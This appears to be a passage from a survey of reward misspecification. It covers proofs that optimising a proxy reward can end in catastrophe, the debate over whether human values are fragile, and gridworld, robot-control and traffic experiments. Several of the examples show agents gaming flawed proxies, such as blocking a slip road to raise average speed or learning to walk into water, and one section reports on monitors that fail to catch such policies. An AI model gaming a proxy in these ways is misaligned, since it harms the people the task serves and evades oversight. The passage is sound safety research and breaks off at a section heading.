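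A fall from 18.8 to 14.1 is disappointing but not catastrophic. The second theorem identifies when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that, for any fixed level, no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the true reward stays above that level. If an uncounted attribute can also fall far enough, optimisation brings the true reward down to any chosen level.

The argument works for any level u. Among the possible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy reward. From there, the optimiser can again lower an uncounted attribute and raise a counted one, which raises the proxy reward further. The new state must therefore be worth less than u. An optimiser that keeps improving the proxy eventually exceeds the highest proxy reward of any state worth at least u, and from then on every state it reaches is worth less than u.

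Suppose, for example, that the true reward is the sum of two attributes, A and B, and that limited resources require eᴬ + eᴮ ≤ 20. The true reward is highest, at 4.61, when A and B are both 2.30. An optimiser whose proxy reward is A alone can raise A to 2.94 by lowering B to 0, and to 2.996 by lowering B to −10. That last gain of about 0.05 in A reduces the true reward from 2.9 to −7. Someone watching only the proxy would see it almost stop rising, but would not see the true reward fall.

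If the limit were A + B ≤ 10, the optimiser could trade B for A one for one indefinitely, and the true reward could stay at 10. The theorem therefore depends on diminishing returns, which are common, and on an attribute with a very low floor, which is less obviously common. It also assumes that people set the proxy once and never change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can in theory gain from the optimiser if they keep changing the proxy as the state changes.

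### Being wrong about a few outcomes

Designers may leave nothing out and still get some values wrong. Cross and colleagues study an agent that must pass a test, which they call a proxy condition, before deployment. The test guarantees that the agent's values are close to human values in a specified sense.

In this argument, an optimiser is a procedure that starts with a probability for each state of the world and shifts probability towards states the agent values. With zero optimising power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected value by the agent's standards, and as power grows without limit, all the probability moves to states whose value is arbitrarily close to the agent's maximum. The agent's values are catastrophic if every such optimiser, from every starting point, lowers expected human value to its minimum.

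The first result assumes a world with a finite number of states, N, each of which people value between 0 and 1, and a test that allows the agent to be wrong about a fixed share of them. If people consider no state perfect, meaning worth exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the test allows even one error. The proof constructs such a proxy by assigning the worst state a value of 1 and leaving all other values unchanged. If people consider m states perfect, the proxy must usually misjudge those too, because an optimiser could otherwise settle on one of them. The test then has to allow m + 1 errors for the proxy to pass. Twenty railway switches have about a million possible states, and a test that rules out even one error would have to check them all.

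The railway with two switches, where the proxy is wrong only about the crash, shows what happens as optimising power increases towards the limit. One optimiser that fits the definition multiplies each state's starting probability by eᵏᵍ, where g is the value the agent assigns to the state and k is the optimising power, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose crashes have a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other three states are equally likely.

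| Optimising power | Chance of a crash | Expected proxy value | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 5.7% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 70 | 77% | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Optimisation helps at first because it mostly replaces delays with trains that run straight through. Human value peaks at a power of about 17 and then collapses, while the proxy keeps rising. Making crashes rarer at the start postpones the collapse. A crash becomes more likely than the best state at a power of 58 if crashes start at one in 1,000, and at 127 if they start at one in a million.

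Cross and colleagues' second result covers worlds that vary continuously. The test now draws states at random and requires the proxy to be within some tolerance of the human value nearly all the time. However small the tolerance and however rare the permitted exceptions, some catastrophic proxy passes. The proof flattens the human value function slightly at the top and bottom, then adds a spike that reaches 1 at the worst state and is thin enough to escape the test. (It also adds a thin dip elsewhere, so that the proxy still covers the whole range from 0 to 1.)

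This proves that such proxies exist but does not show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. To estimate a probability, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Trained networks tend towards simple functions, so one could give simpler proxies more weight. But the probability of a given proxy would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can make it as large or as small as one likes.

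A thin spike is also hard for an optimiser to find. If it covers one state in 10,000, a tester who checks 10,000 random states will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and so will an optimiser that tries as many states at random. The spike becomes dangerous when the optimiser searches far more states than the testers did, or searches more cleverly. A very capable agent could realistically do this, but the theorem assumes it by letting optimising power grow without limit.

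A stricter test would exclude spikes by requiring the proxy to be within ε of the true reward at every state. Maximising the proxy would then lose at most 2ε of true reward, because the proxy is at most ε too high at its own maximum and at most ε too low at the true optimum. Checking a finite sample of states cannot establish that the proxy is this close everywhere without further assumptions, since a spike may lie between the samples.

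### Errors in how much things matter

Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that includes every attribute people value but trades them off at the wrong rates. The state that maximises this proxy lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nobody can improve one attribute without worsening another. But it can lie anywhere on the frontier, so the worst possible loss depends on the worst frontier state. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but maximising some proxies of this kind means giving up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

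How much value a wrong reward loses depends heavily on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people value 2a + b and the agent maximises a + 2b, where a and b are non-negative. If a and b can add up to at most 10, the frontier is straight. The agent chooses b = 10, and people get 10 out of a possible 20, a loss of half. If instead their squares can add up to at most 100, the frontier is curved. The agent then chooses a mixture, and people get 17.9 out of a possible 22.4, a loss of a fifth.

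On a straight frontier, a small error can also flip the choice from one end to the other. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a state that gives no reward. When it leaves, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to a goal state, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. The worst thing it can do is stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

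Suppose the goal earns 20 and the agent leaves the common state once every 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the proxy reward matches the true reward everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is 0.15 instead of −1. The cycle still has the highest proxy reward, so the error does no harm. If the proxy reward there is 0.25, staying in that state beats the cycle, and the agent earns a true reward of −1 per step forever. The switch happens at about 0.2. The cliff edge here lies in the space of reward functions, because a small further error changes the proxy's optimal policy from the best to the worst under the true reward. The bound of 2ε still holds, but it gives little reassurance because an error that is small relative to the goal's reward of 20 can be large relative to the average of 0.19 per step.

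Unlike a spike, this error has a plausible cause. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Common methods for learning rewards from people's choices treat the chosen option as rewarding in itself, even when it is only a means to an end. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them partly by where they lead, these methods learn how promising each state is instead of how rewarding it is, even with unlimited data. In the three-state example, this mistake is enough to produce the worst policy. The theorem about bad outcomes covers only this example, though, and real choices are unlikely to fit the model exactly. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

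### How much a safe reward has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information designers must supply to get a safe proxy reward. They compare two agents that don't know what people want. The first also knows nothing about the world, so its policy is useless but harmless, like that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second understands the world perfectly and maximises a reward unrelated to what people want, so it may rearrange everything. They set a threshold between the two agents' expected true rewards and treat anything below it as catastrophic.

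Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits that a proxy must carry about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here V is the threshold. The quantity q is the expected true reward from maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The expression in square brackets is large when V is far above q, meaning that an arbitrary goal leads to results far below the threshold. The last quantity, p, measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

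With V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a billion, the designers must supply about 4 billion bits. Judging which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need billions of comparisons if they used only comparisons.

The division by p reflects the need for a contingency plan. Describing one safe outcome achieves little if the agent cannot reach it, so designers need backups. If each outcome is attainable with probability p, they need to describe about 1/p outcomes. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

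These figures depend on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. From knowing that one blackout is bad, we would then learn nothing about another blackout a minute later. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into classes, with rewards that are the same within a class and independent between classes. Here p is the attainability of the most attainable class. Marklund and colleagues argue that p is still tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable.

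That seems wrong for the classes people care about. "The grid keeps running much as it does today" covers very many detailed histories, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If even one class is attainable half the time, the bound in the example falls from 4 billion bits to 8. The theorem is therefore most worrying where safe outcomes have no simple common feature that a proxy could learn.

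Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. An agent starts from a base policy chosen without information and shifts towards higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base. The resulting policy follows the same exponential formula as in the railway table, with optimisation pressure in place of power. However few bits of information the designers can supply, some combination of proxy and pressure improves on the base policy, provided that the base policy mixes options of unequal true value.

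The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small positive factor, plus random noise. As optimisation pressure rises from zero, the average true reward initially changes at a rate equal to that factor times the variance in true reward among the starting options. This rate is positive, so a small amount of pressure helps.

For any proxy under this formula, the true reward initially changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy among the starting options. In the railway example, the covariance is about 0.04 when crashes start at one in 1,000, so human value rises at first. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the covariance is −0.01 and human value falls immediately, from 0.50 to 0.26 at a power of 10. Gentle optimisation helps when the proxy is accurate for the options that the base policy commonly produces.

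The claim that full optimisation pressure ends in catastrophe comes from the information bound, which relies on a doubtful assumption of independence. Goldilocks' Law does not prove that claim, nor does it locate the peak, and designers who see only the proxy cannot find the peak from their own data. Early stopping and penalties for moving away from a base policy are both attempts to stop near it.

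### Designs that lie near a disaster

A small difference in an AI's design can also separate a good outcome from a catastrophe. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses the term "near miss" for an AI whose goals are almost right but wrong in a way that makes the outcome worse than if nobody had tried to give it human goals. The simplest case is a sign error. An AI contains a perfect description of what people value, V, but a fault makes it maximise −V, so it produces the worst outcome it can. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, a stock example of an alien goal, might kill everyone but would have no reason to torment anyone.

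People do make small errors of this kind. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that appeared to come from Google. Charles Delavan meant to reply that it was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Either a correct reply or gibberish would have prevented this.

Tomasik infers that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment improves, from close to zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values to zero if the attempt succeeds completely. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the possible suffering, even a perfect solution could remove only that millionth. For anyone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, a sign error with a probability above one in a million would outweigh that benefit. Tomasik presents this as a simplistic calculation,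 and he is unsure whether near misses are worse overall than other failures, because an AI with nearly human values might at least know to avoid the worst forms of agony.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than the quick death of everyone. An AI that contains a full description of human values breaks this rule, because the description also identifies the worst outcomes. A sign error could make the AI pursue those outcomes, and an extortionist could use the description to find the most effective threats.

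Yudkowsky explains why adding a decoy to the AI's goals would not solve the problem. The decoy would make the worst possible event something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, so that an AI with its sign flipped would fill the universe with pieces of paper. But the AI could work out that nobody would ever produce the paper if its own goals did not mention it, so it would have a reason to delete the decoy from any successor it built. Yudkowsky prefers to leave information about what is worse than death out of the AI's goals. An early AI would have a limited task, and the people who label examples for it would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign would then not single out anything worse than death.

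Yudkowsky does not apply the principle to ordinary extinction, because any AI powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe is also close to an AI that could cause one. With extinction, designers can only try to prevent the errors, as they do with a calculator that is one sign away from answering −34 instead of 34. Outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target, so it may be possible to stay well away from them.

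How close V is to −V depends on the measure. They differ by one symbol in a program, but they rank every pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Cross and colleagues measure distance by how often two value functions disagree, so a sign error is enormous on their measure. Even a brief test would reveal the error, unless it arose after testing.

A measure of distance is useful here only if real errors tend to be small by that measure. Typing mistakes and hardware faults make small changes to code, while limited training data leaves errors that are small on average over familiar situations. Tomasik and Yudkowsky are concerned with errors in code, for which redundant checks are a natural remedy. Those checks do little about errors from limited data, because code without any such fault may still specify a proxy with a hidden spike.

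### The case that values are not fragile

Cross and colleagues trace the claim that human value is fragile to a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky. The essay's examples concern a powerful AI whose makers forget one thing that people value. The future might be one pleasant moment repeated for ever if they forget boredom, or there might be nobody to enjoy it if they forget consciousness.

Critics reply that values learned from data are unlikely to go wrong in this way. Someone describing a human face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but an image model trained on photographs draws faces that have them. A system that has learned from many examples of what people value may get everything roughly right, and people might find the future it produced wonderful even if it was not the best possible.

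When the true reward has a smooth peak, small smooth errors in the proxy lose little reward. Suppose the peak has curvature k and the proxy's slope is wrong by e. The proxy's peak is then e/k away from the true one, and maximising the proxy loses only e²/(2k). With k = 1 and e = 0.1, the loss is 0.005, and halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

Defenders of the fragility argument answer that an image model produces typical faces, whereas the relevant test is the image that a face detector would score highest among all possible images. When researchers search without restriction for the image that most activates part of a neural network, they tend to get noise and high-frequency patterns that resemble nothing. Critics can accept this and still reply that finding such images takes a determined search, so a system that does not search that hard may never find one.

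Much of this disagreement comes from not specifying which errors are present and what kind of process acts on them. Fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so it depends on both. A strong maximiser may ruin the world with values that a milder optimiser could pursue safely. Two sets of values that seem alike to people may also be far apart in a network's internal representation, and sets that seem different to people may be close together there.

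Critics also doubt that an AI would suddenly take control with its values fixed for good. If AI systems instead become a growing part of the economy while people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence. Many companies and institutions already have aims that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure keep many of them in check. Those checks work partly because no single actor is much stronger than all the others, which might not remain true.

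Another objection is that the fragility argument may prove too much. People's values differ slightly, so if slight differences ruin any strongly optimised future, nobody should expect much from a future optimised for someone else's values. One can accept that conclusion or take it as a reason to doubt the argument.

The two sides also apply different standards of evidence. Critics mostly predict what is likely to happen, while many defenders ask what anyone could verify beforehand, as an engineer would with a bridge far longer than any yet built. Proofs that catastrophic proxies exist matter a great deal when the standard is verification, and much less when it is likelihood.

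Better evidence about the shape of the true reward near a proxy's optimum would help to settle whether small errors in a learned reward lead to disaster. If a learned proxy places the edge of the dial at 1.01 instead of 1, the policy aims for 1.01 and earns −10, a loss of 11. At a rounded peak with a curvature of 1, the same displacement lowers the reward by 0.00005. The errors in learned values can therefore be as smooth as critics expect and still lead to disaster if the best outcomes lie beside an edge.

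Researchers could test the two views by optimising a learned reward harder and harder and having people judge the results at each stage. Accuracy on typical cases will not settle the dispute, since both sides expect it to be high. A gradual levelling-off in people's judgements would support the critics, and a sudden fall would support the defenders. The test would have to search for errors at least as thoroughly as the deployed system will, because the largest error the system can reach matters more than the average one.

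## Experiments in gridworlds and simulated control

Simulated worlds let researchers watch a learner find an edge without real damage when it falls. The best-known example is cliff walking, a standard exercise on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The learner starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. Each step earns −1, except a step into the cliff, which earns −100 and returns the learner to the start. The shortest route goes up one row, along the cliff edge and down to the goal in 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

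During training, the learner takes the action it currently rates highest 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. On a square beside the cliff, it therefore steps over the edge 2.5 per cent of the time. In a crossing of ten such squares, the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent.

### Why two learners choose different routes

Q-learning and SARSA are two ways of learning from these steps. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows if the learner takes action a in state s. Suppose it does so, earns r and arrives in state s′, where its next action is a′. The Q-learning update is

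Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

and the SARSA update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning and SARSA both move the old estimate of an action's value a fraction α of the way towards a new one. Q-learning bases the new estimate on the best action available in the next state, s′, whether or not the learner takes it. SARSA uses the action the learner does take, even if that action is random.

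If the value estimates are correct for a learner that never moves at random, then on an edge square five steps from the goal, moving right is worth −5 and moving up or left is worth −7. Stepping off the edge is worth −113, because the learner loses 100 and then needs another 13 steps. Q-learning always values this square at −5. SARSA usually uses −5 but occasionally uses one of the lower values, including −113, so its average is −7.8. This difference of 2.8 on each of ten squares far outweighs the four extra steps of the top route, so SARSA learns a detour while Q-learning learns the edge path.

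*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines an on-policy method as one that evaluates and improves the same policy that generates its data. SARSA is on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns about a policy that makes no random moves while following one that does. Q-learning seems to find wider routes first and then shorten them, so it may fall off the cliff more often as its estimates improve.

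The value of a square near the edge therefore depends on the policy the agent follows. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, calculated these values for a similar grid with a reward of 50 at the goal. Under a random policy, squares near the cliff have low values even when they are close to the goal, whereas under the best policy every square has a high value. Jensen also trained an agent that always took the action it rated highest. Early in training, it had learned that the cliff was bad but not where the goal was. It later converged to the best route, which runs along the edge.

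### Which learner is right

If the random moves continue, SARSA's detour is the better choice and earns more reward during training than Q-learning's edge path. If exploration stops once both learners have settled on a route, Q-learning reaches the goal in 13 steps without falling, while SARSA takes a few more. If exploration fades out gradually and learning continues, SARSA also ends up on the edge path. The same happens on the dial, where less noise moves the best aim closer to the edge.

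Walking one row further from the cliff adds two steps, which lose two points. If a share ε of moves is random, the edge path brings about 10 × ε/4 falls per crossing, and each fall loses about 107 points, including the steps it wastes. The two routes are equally good when ε is about 0.75 per cent. At that rate, a learner on the edge path still falls about once in 50 crossings, which is acceptable only because each fall loses so few points. If the penalty were 10,000, the edge path would be better only if ε were below 0.008 per cent.

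Q-learning ignores random moves only if they come from the learner's own exploration. If a slippery floor moved the learner sideways on 10 per cent of steps, Q-learning would account for the slips, because they would affect which state s′ it reached, and it too would keep away from the edge. The risk is greatest when designers treat an error as temporary exploration but it persists after training.

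Caution early in training need not hinder later learning. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) compared Q-learning on a cliff grid with Expected SARSA, a version of SARSA that averages over the possible next actions. Q-learning soon formed a rough estimate of the best route and then tended to walk along the edge, while Expected SARSA quickly learned to avoid it. A third method, G-learning, avoided the cliff even better because it favoured routes far from it early on. G-learning also converged to the correct values faster than the other two.

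A learner can sometimes change how random its own moves are. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a grid where a gold coin earns 50 points and a flask of whisky on the way earns 5. Drinking the whisky makes 90 per cent of the agent's later moves random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. They tested Rainbow, an extended form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and found that it drank the whisky because Q-learning valued the position after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. When they gave Rainbow the SARSA update instead, it learned to walk around the flask.

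### An edge that moves after training

In cliff walking, the cliff never moves, but Leike and colleagues built a lava world whose layout changes after training. The agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. They trained Rainbow and A2C for a million steps on one layout, then tested them with the bridge one square higher or lower. A direct crossing would score well above zero, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5.

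Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the attempt ended. An agent stuck at the wall for all 100 steps scores −100, so one cannot tell from the averages how many agents burned and how many got stuck. The averages do show that a shift of one square was enough to make a trained policy useless.

Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that could cope with a change in the lava's position. One observes where the lava is and steers around it. The other stays as far as possible from the lava in the training layout, which also protects it from changes it cannot observe in time. Training on a single layout rewards neither policy, because a memorised route scores just as well as one based on observing the lava, and a detour can only add steps. Designers therefore have to build in a safety margin or train the agent on layouts in which the edge moves.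 Leike and colleagues deliberately left out such layouts because training on many versions of the lava world would make the test much easier.

Another of their grids tests whether an agent can learn to cross an island without ever entering the water. The agent represents a robot that is not waterproof, and at each step it receives its distance to the nearest water. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, since neither had a mechanism for using the distance as a constraint. The agents needed these falls as evidence, but the first one would have destroyed a real robot.

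Language models have since attempted the same grids. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained them with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Before training, the models had strongly negative scores on the lava world. Training raised their scores steadily, and scores on separate validation runs rose almost as much. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters both succeeded.

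On the island, however, the smaller models and the 7-billion-parameter model learned to walk into the water. Entering the water and reaching the goal both end the attempt, and the models seem to have confused the two. A model that drowns after a few steps also receives fewer step penalties than one that wanders, so GRPO reinforced the mistake. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 45 points, close to the maximum, but other runs did not. The models reached the edge constantly during training and still moved towards it, because the penalty for drowning was smaller than the penalties for continuing to fail. So experience of an edge helps only if the reward makes falling worse than the alternatives the learner has found so far.

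### Cliffs along the policy gradient

Sullivan and colleagues found cliffs in the space of a network's parameters, rather than in the environment as in a gridworld. They trained PPO agents on 27 tasks, ranging from pole balancing to simulated robots and Atari games, and saved snapshots at regular intervals. For each snapshot, they estimated the policy gradient from a million steps of experience, moved the parameters a fixed distance along it and measured the return at 30 points on the way.

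They counted a snapshot as facing a cliff if the return fell by at least half within the first tenth of that distance. The drop also had to equal at least a quarter of the full range of returns seen in that task, so that random variation would not be counted as a cliff. To compare A2C and PPO, they trained each agent for another 2,048 steps from one of 12 cliff or 12 ordinary snapshots and measured its return over 1,000 attempts before and after. They repeated this ten times for every snapshot.

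In one of the eight settings, with 2,048 steps of experience per update and a step size of 0.0001, A2C lost 7.0 per cent of its return at the cliffs and gained 4.4 per cent elsewhere. PPO lost 0.2 per cent at the cliffs and 0.1 per cent elsewhere.

An average loss of 7 per cent is small compared with a cliff that takes away at least half the return. But that average could come from one update in seven losing half the return and the rest changing nothing, or from a modest loss on every update. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, where the agent can recover, but it would matter a great deal if a single bad policy could cause permanent damage.

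Whether a drop counts as a cliff also depends on scale, because any peak looks like a cliff when plotted over a large enough distance and any continuous drop looks gentle over a small enough one. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge this but have two reasons to think most of their cliffs are real. A2C did worse at them in every setting. And for a simulated double pendulum, the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction, which a poor choice of scale would not explain.

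The most extreme cliffs appeared in fairly easy tasks, such as balancing a pole, while the harder Atari games had mostly flat and noisy landscapes. The experiments do not show which part of PPO protected it. Clipping is the obvious candidate, but other researchers have attributed much of PPO's general advantage to implementation details.

### Walking robots on the edge of failure

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied what a typical update would do, rather than looking along one direction for a cliff. They took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, saved at different stages of training with PPO and two other methods, TD3 and SAC. From each policy they made 1,000 separate updates, each with a different batch of data, and measured the return of each updated policy.

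The main measure is the chance that an update leaves the return below half of its most common value. This chance was above zero for many policies and reached roughly 10 per cent for some. It varied widely among policies with similar average returns, so an engineer who compared them by average return alone could not tell which were more likely to suffer such a drop at the next update.

Rahn and colleagues compared two policies that made a one-legged hopping robot move differently but had similar returns. One produced an upright gait that was very stable but could be slower. The other produced a curved, leaning gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to fail after an update. The second policy had in effect given up some safety margin for speed, although nobody had specified that trade-off.

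Comparing pairs of successful and failed policies, each pair produced by single updates to the same original policy, showed how the failures happened. In nearly every pair, the two robots earned reward at almost exactly the same rate until one suddenly misstepped, so the reward per step gave no warning of the failure. After the misstep, a simulated two-legged walker fell, which ended the attempt. A running robot called HalfCheetah instead got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

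Such a landscape is also dangerous at the end of training. If a tenth of updates from a given policy lead to failure, someone who stops after one more update has a one in ten chance of keeping a failed policy. Testing would reveal a complete failure, but not a policy that works now and would fail after a slight change to the robot. Rahn and colleagues therefore advise against simply deploying the last policy of a training run. They typically found no deep valleys of low return between policies from the same run, and they could move from an unstable policy to a much more stable one with a comparable return.

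Researchers can also compare training methods by how well their policies tolerate small changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* found wider safe regions around evolved policies than around PPO's, but it counted only policies that could do their task. In the last five tasks of each sequence, this rule excluded 27 per cent of PPO's snapshots and 3 per cent of those from a genetic algorithm. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often each method produced a policy that didn't work.

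By contrast, *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted the surroundings of the best policies that PPO and SAC had found for several of the same simulated robots, and the peaks looked smooth and almost spherical. The landscapes were much rougher when the optimiser chose the force at every moment directly instead of adjusting a network. The smooth peaks can be consistent with the rough terrain found in other studies, because a plot shows only a thin slice of a space with thousands of dimensions, and the landscape may be smoother around a final optimum than around the policies that training passes through.

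### How randomness smooths an edge

The disagreement may also arise from differences in how random the policies are. On the cliff grid, a network scores each action, and a deterministic policy always takes the action with the highest score. If an arbitrarily small change in the parameters raises the score of "down" above that of "right" on one edge square, a policy that had a return of −13 will fall every time it reaches that square and never reach the goal.

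Now suppose the policy steps down at that square with probability p and otherwise walks the edge path perfectly. It falls p/(1 − p) times on average before it gets past. If the square is six steps from the start, each fall costs 106 points, so the average loss is

106 × p / (1 − p)

The loss is about 1 point at p = 0.01, 12 at p = 0.1 and 106 at p = 0.5. It now grows smoothly with p, and an update that raises p from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only about 1 point. The learner can detect this increase and reverse the update if it samples enough attempts to include some falls.

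Randomness therefore replaces a sudden drop with a slope, but also causes occasional falls. Rahn and colleagues measured their policies without randomness, so the landscape they found may be rougher than the averaged landscape on which a random policy trains. Their results are still relevant to deployment, where engineers often turn randomness off.

The benefit of smoothing varies from task to task. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) trained policies with different amounts of randomness and found that the landscape depends heavily on the environment. On HalfCheetah, every amount led to a similar final reward. The paper also concludes that the shape of the landscape would make policy optimisation difficult even with a perfect estimate of the gradient.

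Some of that shape comes from how researchers set up the simulation. Many end an attempt as soon as a simulated humanoid falls over, which saves computing time. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that this adds discontinuities to the landscape, which hurt methods that calculate the slope directly from the simulator's equations. A fall that ends the attempt forfeits all later reward, whereas a robot that could get up again would lose only a few seconds' worth. Part of the evidence for cliffs in simulated control therefore reflects this common convention, which is more realistic for machines that break when they fall than for those that don't.

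### Abrupt drops as agents become more capable

In all these experiments except the language models' mistake on the island, the reward matched, or nearly matched, what the designers wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead trained agents on deliberately flawed proxies and measured the true reward separately. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each, they trained networks of different sizes, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

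| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No |
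| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood sugar | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

The average-speed proxy shows how a drop can be abrupt. An agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average commuting time, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

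A calculation shows why the agent prefers to stop. Suppose a merging car travels at 20 metres per second and slows each of N cars on the motorway from 30 to 29. Merging adds 20 to the total speed and subtracts N, so stopping gives the higher average whenever N is above 20. There are no intermediate stages between merging and blocking the slip road for an observer to notice, so the true reward drops at once if a network finds the blocking strategy.

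Finer control and longer training can also make an agent more capable, as a larger network can. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had caused no such problem. Greater capability sometimes helped. The penalty for shooting made larger networks fly more skilfully and survive longer, which also raised their game score.

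Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward would not have caught most of these failures, because the two were positively correlated in most cases, even for the fully trained agents that exploited the difference between them. In the environments where Pan and colleagues tested this, only the traffic proxy that measures average speed was negatively correlated with the true reward.

These drops are stronger evidence that an agent's behaviour can change unexpectedly than that the change will be catastrophic. Pan and colleagues compared policies with one another, not with what would have happened without an agent, so a sharp drop may still leave people better off than if no agent had been deployed. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. In the blood sugar task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which was priced at 32 cents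 a unit, against $1,350 for a visit to an emergency department. The true reward fell because it counted only money, though many patients would gladly pay for the lower risk. The abrupt drops also appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they show that a larger successor to a safe agent may behave quite differently, but not that a single agent will change suddenly during training.

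Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect the change without access to the true reward. They collected 74 policies, 38 of which they had labelled problematic, and measured how far each policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a problematic policy as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best result was 88.9 per cent, on a traffic task with a bottleneck. The same measure scored 52.7 per cent on the motorway proxy that counts average speed, and every measure fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. A policy that has overshot into catastrophe may thus take individual actions that look ordinary, and a monitor that detects one kind of failure may miss another.

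## Language models in training and in use

Pan and colleagues found sudden drops when they compared separately trained networks. With language models, researchers can track what happens within a single training run by training one model further and scoring it along the way with both the proxy reward and a better measure. Developers can often reverse a drop by going back to an earlier version of the model, if they kept one.

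Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores are a proxy for what people would prefer.

### How the true score rises and falls

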